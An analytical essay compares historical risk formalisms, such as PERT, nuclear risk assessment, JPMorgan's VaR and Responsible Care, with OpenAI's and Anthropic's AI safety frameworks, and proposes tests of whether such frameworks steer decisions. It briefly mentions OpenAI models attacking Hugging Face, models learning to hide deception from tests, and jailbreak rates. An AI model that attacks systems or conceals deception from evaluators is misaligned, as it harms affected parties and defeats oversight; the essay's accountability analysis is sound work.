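Anthropic's research threshold is the most recent of seven cases in which an organisation used a formalism to describe its own risk or progress.

| Case | Who demanded it | Who read it | Could a result block anything? | What happened when it came close | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT on Polaris | The Navy's programme office | Congress, auditors and the press, but few managers | No, though a bad forecast could prompt managers to act | After a trial forecast in 1958, the contractor took remedial action, perhaps for other reasons | The Defense Department made a version compulsory for large contracts |
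| Reactor risk assessment | The AEC, under pressure to justify itself | Congress and the public, later regulators and operators | Not in 1975, but since 1998 a high number can count against a licence change | At Davis-Besse, officials accepted an estimate above their usual limit | It became routine in regulation |
| Nimrod safety case | Military safety rules | Almost nobody | Yes, an unresolved hazard could require repairs or limits on flying | The project team graded the hazard "Tolerable" | A new regulator still requires safety cases |
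| JPMorgan's VaR limit | The bank's managers and its regulators | Managers daily, investors quarterly | Yes, a breach should have made traders sell | Leaders raised the limit, then a new model halved the figure | Regulators replaced VaR in their capital rules |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, then governments | Staff, executives, regulators and critics | Yes, unless the chief executive overrules it | OpenAI read one rule narrowly in February 2026, but held back work on Astra in August | It remains, alongside stricter internal rules |
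| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic | Staff, recruits, governments and critics | Yes, both training and release | Anthropic added costly safeguards but narrowed its security standard | Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Anthropic | Executives and METR, then investors | Barely, since crossing it brings no general duty to pause | Anthropic reported in August that it was below the threshold, and in November that it had met it | It remains, and Anthropic has delayed training |

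Why a method was commissioned tells us little about how useful it will be. The AEC wanted publicity and got a tool that regulators still use, while a legal requirement produced the flawed Nimrod safety case. Who reads the analysis seems to matter more. Reactor risk assessment improved after experts outside the agency read it closely and published its flaws, whereas the errors in the Nimrod document remained because nobody who knew the aircraft saw them.

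At Davis-Besse, JPMorgan, OpenAI and Anthropic, people loosened or reinterpreted a limit just when it was about to constrain them. The Nimrod team already assumed that the aircraft was safe, so it had no need to evade its safety case.

### What AI frameworks share with the older cases

The cases are most alike in that the party making the assessment has a stake in the result. The Navy office reported on its own progress against the schedule, the AEC ran the study of the reactors it was promoting, and the analyst who built JPMorgan's model worked for the trading side. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise test their own models, judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and decide what an unclear rule means. An assessor with a stake in the result can reach a convenient answer without cheating. Anthropic miscounted a survey answer in its February risk report, which made the risk look smaller, as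 JPMorgan's spreadsheet error had. METR, an outsider, pointed out Anthropic's error.

Revision near a trigger is another strong similarity between the cases, though not a uniform one. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. In April 2026 it clarified its research threshold, which readers had found ambiguous. According to Anthropic, the old wording could have meant a doubling in either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and the company chose the rate of progress. There were good reasons for that choice, but Anthropic's own estimate of a fourfold productivity gain would have put it well past a threshold based on productivity. However, the company did not change the figure of 2 as its estimates approached it.

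Most frameworks also lack a measurable trigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that risk thresholds are often implied by a company's responses, such as restricting access or delaying a release, rather than based on measurable evidence of harm. In Bengio and colleagues' comparison of twelve frameworks, only xAI and Magic, a small coding company, define their thresholds by scores on capability tests. Even a numerical trigger can become less informative as models improve. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best tests.

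Vague triggers are widespread in AI safety frameworks, but the historical parallel is only moderate. Vague milestones caused problems for the Navy before PERT, and the word "Tolerable" gave the Nimrod team room for error. However, JPMorgan's limit was exact to the million dollars, and the bank still got around it. A precise trigger makes evasion easier to see, but only if someone is checking.

The cases are also moderately similar in having different versions for insiders and outsiders. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report gave the same central estimate but expressed different degrees of doubt. That is a milder discrepancy than in the case of some defence contractors, which ran façade systems for the government.

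The cases match least closely on whether the document was finished after the decision. Google's late model card resembles the reassuring odds that an AEC official gave the press before the draft reactor study appeared. But a late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, and OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish their safety reports with the model. OpenAI's standard for safeguards on a Critical model is a better AI example, because the company was still writing the standard when it already had the model.

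### What has no close counterpart

AI companies have accepted expensive delays before any catastrophe. OpenAI held back work on Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks. The closest parallel in the older cases is the order that stopped JPMorgan's traders in March 2012, after they had built most of the position. The AI companies' delays are better evidence that safety concerns affected decisions than that the frameworks did.

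The AI companies also let outside reviewers look at internal material. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser too, but that adviser, QinetiQ, approved the safety case without reading the reports. METR's staff, by contrast, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's data. This difference could easily disappear, because METR needs the company's permission to do its work.

Some of these reviewers publish their disagreement. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to amend the report in response, so it published an updated review alongside the original. A company that wanted only a certificate would have little reason to accept public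 criticism like this.

Anthropic has also volunteered bad news. Mowshowitz took the August report as mildly good news overall, because any company would have made some mistakes and Anthropic had disclosed its own. But his view depended on the presumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of a voluntary disclosure cannot check.

These features have a precedent in the later history of reactor risk assessment, when the NRC commissioned the Lewis review and then circulated its criticism. Outside review of the AI frameworks therefore resembles nuclear regulation after 1978, although the way companies write and apply the frameworks resembles the older failures.

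### Responsible Care and the problem of selection

Case studies overrepresent dramatic failures, because a bank whose traders obey their limits doesn't get a Senate inquiry. A collection of famous cases therefore can't show how often a formalism fails. Researchers have a much larger sample in the chemical industry, where hundreds of plants adopted the same voluntary safety programme and hundreds of others did not.

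The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce their waste but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. AI safety frameworks have similar arrangements.

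King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

Firms that polluted heavily for their industry were more likely to join, as were large and well-known ones. This creates a selection problem. If members cut their emissions by 10% and non-members by 5%, the programme may have worked, or heavily polluting plants may have had more easy cuts to make. Selection could also make the programme look less effective than it was, if firms joined because they expected trouble they could not fix.

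After King and Lenox adjusted for firms' size, branch of industry, public visibility and existing emissions, members still improved their relative emissions slightly more slowly than non-members. In a separate analysis of total emissions, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined.

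The study also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between firms. The disadvantage for members was then no longer statistically significant. But this comparison uses only firms that joined or left during the period to estimate the effect of membership, and 130 of the eventual 160 members had been members from the start. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up members' progress, but only weak reason to think it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

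Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed the selection problem with instrumental variables, which make a firm more likely to join the programme but don't otherwise affect its emissions. One was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed, since members had to adopt the programme or leave. In the 2013 version, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this amounts to roughly four years of lost progress. The estimate depends on the instrument, and would be too high if firms that joined trade associations early also tended to have older plants that were harder to clean up, because the effect of the plants' age would be attributed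 to the programme.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, the estimate was only 0.66. The first estimate implies that the plants would otherwise have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 a year, so preventing 0.66 would be a fall of about 15%. Both estimates show a reduction, but they differ so much that the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

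A voluntary programme can therefore improve some kinds of conduct and not others. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas a slow release of toxic gas does neither. King and Lenox point out that the industry was protecting its shared reputation, which it could do by changing perceptions as well as by polluting less. If AI companies behave in the same way, we should expect their frameworks to work better against failures that would be embarrassing and easy to trace than against slow or hidden ones.

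Critics of the programme wanted outsiders to check it, and the association made independent certification compulsory from 2005. Researchers usually measure the effect of such a change by comparing members' improvement after it with non-members' improvement over the same period. If members' emissions fall from 100 to 80 and non-members' from 60 to 48, both have fallen by 20%, and certification has probably had no effect.

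*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this kind of comparison for 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, adjusting for selection, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, but it could have missed a modest benefit because accidents are rare.

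The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but didn't require any particular level of emissions. Power had described this habit of inspecting the system of control instead of the activity itself. An AI auditor who confirms that a company has an advisory group and a reporting procedure would be doing the same. METR's reviews are more promising because METR checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

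The American Chemistry Council still publishes its members' progress, and its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without a figure for non-members, a reader can't tell how much of the reduction is due to the programme.

### When display turns into practice

Some organisations begin to follow procedures they adopted for show. Sociologists call this recoupling, meaning that the gap between formal rules and actual work closes. András Tilcsik's 2010 article *From Ritual to Reality* describes a government agency in a post-communist country whose leaders at first kept a new budgeting procedure mostly for appearances. They had to hire people who could run it, and those people believed in it. As the new staff gained influence, the agency began to use the procedure.

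Something similar could happen at Anthropic if people drawn by its safety practices stay and are promoted to run the departments that must follow the policy.

Recoupling can also go badly. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate*, a 2010 study of an American primary school, describes a new head who enforced accountability rules that teachers had been able to work around. This caused turmoil because the teachers lost routines that had helped them make sense of their work. A bad formalism can do more harm once people follow it. If the NRC's staff had used the accident probabilities of 1975 as firm limits, they would have relied on figures that the Lewis group thought much too uncertain for that purpose.

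The communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen make a bolder claim in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, a 2013 article on corporate social responsibility. They argue that a company's public ideals can improve its conduct even when it doesn't yet live up to them. Stating an ideal gives employees something to aim for and critics a standard to quote back at the company. Critics who treat every gap between words and deeds as hypocrisy may therefore discourage companies from promising anything difficult.

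Nuclear regulation is a clear case of recoupling but gives little support to this claim. The AEC's summary described reactors as already safe, so it gave nobody an ideal to work towards. When reviewers discredited it, the staff became wary of the whole method. An accident, better data and a regulator's needs brought the method back. After Three Mile Island the nuclear industry also set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful and gave three reasons why it differed from Responsible Care. It had few members, regulation had reduced the competition between them, and the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI also has few leading companies, but they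 compete fiercely and no regulator yet has powers over them like the NRC's.

Anthropic's record fits the argument better. Its 2023 promise gave staff a hard but achievable goal, and they built the classifiers. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, the company promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had determined that the model was below the threshold at which its policy required one.

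A company can also close the gap between promise and conduct by lowering the promise. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed tests. The explanation is reasonable, and the three-day delay did no harm, but Anthropic brought the rule closer to its conduct. The withdrawal of the promise to pause was the same kind of change on a much larger scale.

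Companies seem to move toward their public ideals when the goal is achievable and someone inside the company is responsible for achieving it. They are more likely to break the promise when keeping it would mean falling behind rivals. The theory that public ideals change conduct is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say a company hasn't kept its promise yet. But even over the six years of Responsible Care in King and Lenox's data, members' emissions fell no faster than other firms'.

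### Whether a trusted display delays stronger rules

A display can do harm by persuading governments that they need not act, even if everyone who makes it is sincere. The chemical industry's association began in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation, and Responsible Care improved their standing. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one firm's accident did less damage to other chemical firms after the industry set up Responsible Care.

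Regulators responded too. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, examined inspections by the federal agency for workplace safety. Members of the programme received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, but their overall chance of being inspected did not fall. Planned inspections are the only kind not triggered by a plant's current performance, so they are the clearest sign of whom the inspectors trusted. If membership reduced accidents, the members may have earned some of that trust.

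It is harder to show that the programme held back new laws. In an early draft of their certification study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite an estimate that government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Regulation grew this much with the programme in place. It might have grown faster without the programme, but there is no comparable industry against which to measure the difference.

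AI laws have not obviously been slow either. California's act took effect a little over two years after Anthropic published the first framework. The content of the laws is the more serious worry. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so the frameworks may have made a weak law easier to pass and a stricter one seem unnecessary.

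However, legislators with nothing to copy might have passed no law at all, since few of them could have written a threshold for biological risk themselves. A later legislature can also tighten a duty to publish. The NRC took that step when it set numerical safety goals in 1986, but only after a reactor had partly melted down. California, New York and the European Union have not yet set a comparable numerical limit for AI.

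## How to test whether a framework steers decisions

A legislator who wants to base a law on companies' safety frameworks needs to know whether executives follow them, and an engineer choosing between two AI companies might want to know too. Outsiders rarely see direct evidence. Scholars of government research and prosecutors of corporate crime have faced the same problem, and both have drawn up signs to look for.

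### Signs from government research and criminal law

Boswell identifies how an organisation uses research from three indicators: how closely the research fits the organisation's work, whether decision-makers take it up, and how the organisation publicises it. An organisation that uses research to solve problems commissions studies on things it wants to do better. Its decision-makers read them closely, and it cares little whether outsiders notice. An organisation that wants to look competent has weaker links between its researchers and decision-makers, and is keen to publicise the research. An organisation that mainly wants to win an argument commissions studies on the disputed points and shows the studies that support its case to the people it needs to persuade.

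Boswell applied the indicators to the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002, officially to improve its policies. Much of the evidence was inconsistent with that purpose. A study of how countries receive asylum seekers came out in May 2006, after the relevant directive had come into force. Few policy staff knew about the network's studies. The Commission printed large numbers of "nice shiny looking brochures" and posted them to members of the European Parliament.

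But from about 2004 officials began to choose topics more strategically, and they later timed some studies to inform planned proposals. Within the Commission, senior managers valued the network as support for their preferred policies, while the staff who ran it described it as a contribution to policy-making. An evaluator's verdict could therefore have depended on the year they visited and the office they interviewed.

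The indicators have had little validation. Boswell calls the study a "plausibility probe", and it rests on nine interviews, ten questionnaires, three meetings and a set of documents. Boswell had no independent record of the network's function to check the indicators against. Publicity is also a weak indicator for AI companies, because California requires large developers to publish their frameworks whether or not they want attention.

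American prosecutors have a more practical reason to distinguish programmes that work from those that only look effective. A company that breaks the law may get a smaller fine, or avoid prosecution, if it had an effective compliance programme (the training, checks and hotlines meant to prevent crime), so every company has a motive to make its programme look effective. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors consider whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and power, and whether it works in practice. They must also determine whether it is merely a "paper program".

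The guidance breaks these questions into dozens of narrower ones and warns against treating them as a checklist or formula. The most useful ones are about particular events. Has the company stopped or modified a deal because compliance staff objected? Has it refused compliance staff resources, and on what grounds? Can those staff reach the board without going through management? An evaluator at an AI company could ask the same questions about model releases and safety staff.

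Prosecutors' questions have been tested little more than Boswell's indicators. Garrett and Mitchell (2020) write in *Testing Compliance* that there are no good measures of whether compliance programmes reduce violations, and that prosecutors seldom demand the evidence. Of 254 agreements that let companies avoid prosecution or conviction between 2001 and 2012, only 54 required the company to evaluate whether its programme worked. The legal scholar Krawiec goes further, arguing that internal compliance structures don't deter misconduct and may largely be window-dressing. The department's 2026 enforcement policy still expects effective compliance programmes, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The questions reflect long experience of corporate crime, but that isn't evidence that companies with good answers commit less of it.

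### Seven tests for a safety framework

These instruments and the historical cases suggest seven tests:

| Test | What counts for decision use | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis precedes the decision | Results reach executives while they can still change the plan | Staff write the analysis after executives have settled the launch |
| Someone names the deciding result beforehand | A dated note gives the score that would delay a release | People explain which results mattered only after seeing them |
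| At a breach, conduct changes before the measure does | Work stops, or safeguards go up, under the old limit | Executives first raise or redefine the limit |
| Insiders work from the figures outsiders see | Managers plan with the published estimate | Managers plan with a different estimate, or with none |
| The person who can say no has authority and a budget | A reviewer has blocked something and kept the job | Executives can overrule the reviewer or cut the reviewer's staff at will |
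| Someone later scores the forecasts | The company publishes old estimates beside what happened | The estimates are too vague to be wrong |
| Removing the document would change what happens | Staff can identify costly work they did only because of it | Law, customers or plain alarm would have led to the same decision |

Nobody has validated these tests as a set, and the PERT and JPMorgan cases can't validate them because the tests are partly based on those cases. A fair trial would use other organisations whose internal records later became public. People who had seen only the outside evidence would apply the tests, and researchers would compare the results with the internal records.

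The evaluator should give the most weight to what an organization does when it breaches a limit, because redefining the limit is usually easier than stopping work. Changing the measure may still be an honest correction, as the JPMorgan case showed, so the evaluator should check whether the old limit stayed in force while people debated the change.

Naming the result beforehand matters because people can nearly always find a reason to discount a result they dislike. Suppose a company plans to launch a model in June. In April the head of safety writes that the company will delay the launch if more than 5% of attempted jailbreaks succeed, and in May the testers succeed with 7%. Somebody could have called 7% encouraging if the April note didn't exist, but now the executives must either delay the launch or explain why they ignored their own condition. The note would have been useless if the head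 of safety had set the limit at 60%, which nobody expected the testers to reach.

An evaluator can only score forecasts that could be shown to be wrong. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the AI safety institute MIRI, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor knew of no major AI lab that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. Anthropic's risk reports do give ratings, but when no catastrophe has happened, an observer can't easily prove that a risk rated "low" was really "moderate".

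Companies could instead forecast smaller events, such as whether outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within six months. If a company gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each and four happen, its forecasts are probably bad, because if they were accurate, four or more events would happen only about once in 80 times. The company should then also lower its confidence in the same staff's estimates for larger events made with the same methods.

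The most direct test of whether a framework steers decisions is to see what changes when it is removed, but that is also the hardest to observe. One substitute is to compare a company's precautions against dangers the framework covers with its precautions against dangers it doesn't. If the company spends as much on both, the framework probably adds little. Another is to see what happens when a company deletes a commitment. Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause in February 2026 and delayed training in November anyway, which suggests that its leaders didn't need the duty to make that decision. But the old duty might have made them act sooner or for longer.

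### How much one delay should change an outsider's mind

An outsider who sees a company delay a valuable model learns something about whether the company's framework steers its decisions. The outsider can calculate how much with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Imagine 1,000 companies, each with a model that has come close to a threshold during the year. In 300 of them the framework steers decisions, so an outsider who knows nothing else about a company should put the probability that its framework steers decisions at 30%. Suppose half of these 300 make a costly hold, meaning they delay a release or training run at real expense. Of the other 700, 10% do so, for reasons unrelated to the framework.

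| | Costly hold | No hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework steers decisions | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Framework doesn't steer decisions | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 companies that hold, 150 have a framework that steers decisions, so a hold raises the probability that a company has such a framework from 30% to about 68%. Of the 780 that don't hold, 150 have one, so the probability falls to about 19%. One hold is good evidence but leaves considerable doubt. Not holding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because half the companies whose frameworks steer decisions didn't hold.

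The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. A company whose framework has no effect might still delay a model because an accident has frightened its leaders or because customers have complained. If 30% of such companies would hold, 210 of the 700 do, and a hold raises the probability that the framework steers decisions only from 30% to about 42%. OpenAI held back work on Astra soon after its models attacked Hugging Face, so 30% may suit that case better than 10%.

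A second hold would raise the 68% estimate to about 91% if it were independent evidence. But OpenAI delayed Astra and decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, both within about three months of the same attack. If alarm at the attack explains one decision, it may well explain the other, so the second should raise an outsider's estimate by much less than that.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Applied to the two companies, the tests give mixed results:

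| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis precedes decision | Yes for Astra, judging by the dates | Yes for Opus 4, judging by its safeguards | When executives made up their minds |
| Deciding result named beforehand | Partly, since advisers can discount a warning score | Partly, since the research threshold has a number but no fixed consequence | Which result would have reversed a decision |
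| Conduct changes first | No in February 2026, mostly yes in August | No in May 2025, yes in November 2026 | What staff proposed before executives chose |
| Same figures inside and outside | Unclear | Nearly, but with less doubt in public | OpenAI's reports to its advisers, and much of what METR read at Anthropic |
| Authority and budget | Weak | Partial | How often leaders rejected advice or refused resources |
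| Forecasts scored | Weak, since an expected update to the framework hadn't arrived when Astra first looked Critical | Partly, since it grades its Roadmap goals | Internal probability estimates |
| Effect of removing the document | Probably some for Astra, less for GPT-6.1 | Probably some for Opus 4, apparently none for Mythos Preview | What each company would otherwise have done |

OpenAI does worst on authority. Coggins and colleagues point out that its chief executive appoints the advisers, can reject their advice, and is responsible for resourcing the framework. Advisers in that position can still have influence, but they can't insist on another month of testing or on the staff to carry it out.

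At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August 2026 report, and says he would have used the power at least for the next one. Outsiders can't easily tell why the trust didn't use it. The trustees may have thought the report sound, known that METR was already reviewing parts of it, or been reluctant to challenge the company. A short published explanation would have helped.

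According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The company deserves some credit for this correction, and it is a useful precedent, but correcting a rating after finding a fault is less demanding than scoring every forecast on a fixed date.

### How the tests can mislead

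A rule may deter risky plans even if it never blocks one. Engineers who know that reviewers will reject a risky training plan may never submit it, so the public record will show no breach, hold or argument. To find this effect, an evaluator would have to read early drafts or ask engineers which plans they had abandoned. Anthropic's preparations for Opus 4 left visible evidence of this kind of effect, because staff built the classifiers before anyone had established that the model needed them.

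Publicising a delay can be a way of seeking approval. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and in the same essay describes how a reputation for responsible practice attracts recruits. The sacrifices can still be sincere, but a company can make up part of what it loses from a delay by announcing it. An unannounced delay that an evaluator finds in the records a year later is better evidence, because the company could not have made it to win approval.

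Companies can also learn to pass the tests. Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie warn in *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) that inspectors may see a business that has "spruced up" for the visit. They add that companies keep better records of training sessions than of violations, so their data often describe the compliance process rather than what employees do. If evaluators reward dated notes, executives may start to write them and choose conditions that no likely result would breach.

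The former risk assessor writing for MIRI describes a similar danger in training AI. Developers who train a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to hide deception they could otherwise have detected. An evaluator who publishes a fixed list of tests could likewise teach a company to hide its failures.

Random sampling makes it harder to hide analyses written after the decisions they were meant to inform. Suppose a company made 50 important decisions last year and wrote the analysis for ten of them afterward. If the company chooses which ten files to show an auditor, it can leave out all of those, but an auditor who chooses ten at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one. In *Will They Finally Test Compliance?*, Garrett recommends sampling and audits for corporate compliance, along with experiments on what works, and suggests that regulators collect the results and pass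 on the practices that succeed.

Finally, a framework can steer decisions badly, as the flawed risk estimate did at Davis-Besse. A company whose framework does well on most of the tests could still assign its best staff to a danger that is easy to measure while a worse one grows. Anthropic's policy, for example, still has no threshold for hacking. Evidence that a framework steers decisions makes it more urgent to check whether its measure of risk is any good, because mistakes in that measure will affect what the company does.

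### What companies would need to disclose

Most of the missing evidence already exists inside the companies, in emails, minutes and drafts. A dated decision log would collect the important parts. For each major release or training run, staff would record when test results reached the executives, what launch date the executives had already planned, which result would have changed the plan, what the advisers recommended and what the executives chose. An evaluator could then check the order of events and whether anyone had said beforehand which result would change the plan.

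The company could keep the log private at first and, on the day of the decision, publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. If anyone later changed even one word of the log, the code would no longer match. Outsiders would learn nothing about the model from the code, but when they saw the log they could be confident that nobody had rewritten it after the result was known. This wouldn't stop a company from writing a misleading log in the first place.

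When a company revises a threshold, it could apply both the old and new versions for a fixed period, perhaps the next two models, and report the result under each. If the old version would have required a delay and the new one didn't, readers would see what the revision had changed. When METR updated its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it published both versions with an appendix on the differences. Companies could do the same with their risk reports.

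A company could publish the central estimate its executives used, and the range of uncertainty, to show that insiders and outsiders work from the same figures. If it has to remove evidence, it could at least list what kind of evidence is missing. For example, METR included a table in its assessment of Anthropic's research showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The company could provide evidence about safety reviewers' authority by counting how often they advised against a plan, how often executives overruled them, and how many of their requests for staff or computing executives refused. Low numbers would need interpretation, since reviewers who expect to be overruled may stop objecting. For the scoring test, the company would keep a list of numerical forecasts and the dates on which it will check them.

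Companies have reasons to resist such tests. Garrett and Mitchell describe a "compliance trap", in which testing a compliance programme creates a record that prosecutors and plaintiffs can use against the company, so companies sensibly avoid finding out whether their programmes work. An AI company's decision log could do it even more damage in court if the log showed that executives had released a model against advice. Garrett and Mitchell propose requiring companies to report on their efforts to test compliance, while protecting the underlying data and barring the use of those reports in lawsuits. Watchdogs object that companies would use this protection to hide wrongdoing. For AI, a narrow version might protect candid forecasts and dissenting advice but not false statements about them.

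Trade secrecy is the other obstacle. Siemens, a German engineering company, paid over $1.4 billion in bribes and then spent four years under outside monitors. When reporters asked for the monitors' reports in 2014, the Justice Department joined Siemens in objecting that this would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective compliance programme. Garrett and Mitchell find it hard to see why prosecutors would want to keep effective methods of preventing bribery from other companies. Anthropic has a better argument for hiding research that could speed up its rivals, but that argument doesn't justify hiding the date of a decision or the advice that preceded it.

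Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access, could examine what the company can't publish. Anthropic's September announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), says these evaluators could follow decisions as the company makes them, speak directly to staff and verify that the company keeps its commitments. They offer the best chance of learning what would happen without the framework, because they could ask staff what they had planned before a result came in. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive such access and would publish its results.

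Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. It says evaluators should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it. Yet Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which makes the evaluator a business partner as well.

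Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be one because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR published awkward findings in November, which partly answers the objection about independence but not the one about authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, and JPMorgan's supervisors still did not follow up on the VaR breach.

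An evaluator would therefore need rights that don't depend on the company's goodwill. A law could guarantee the evaluator continued access, let it choose which decisions to examine, and protect its right to publish a list of requests the company refused.
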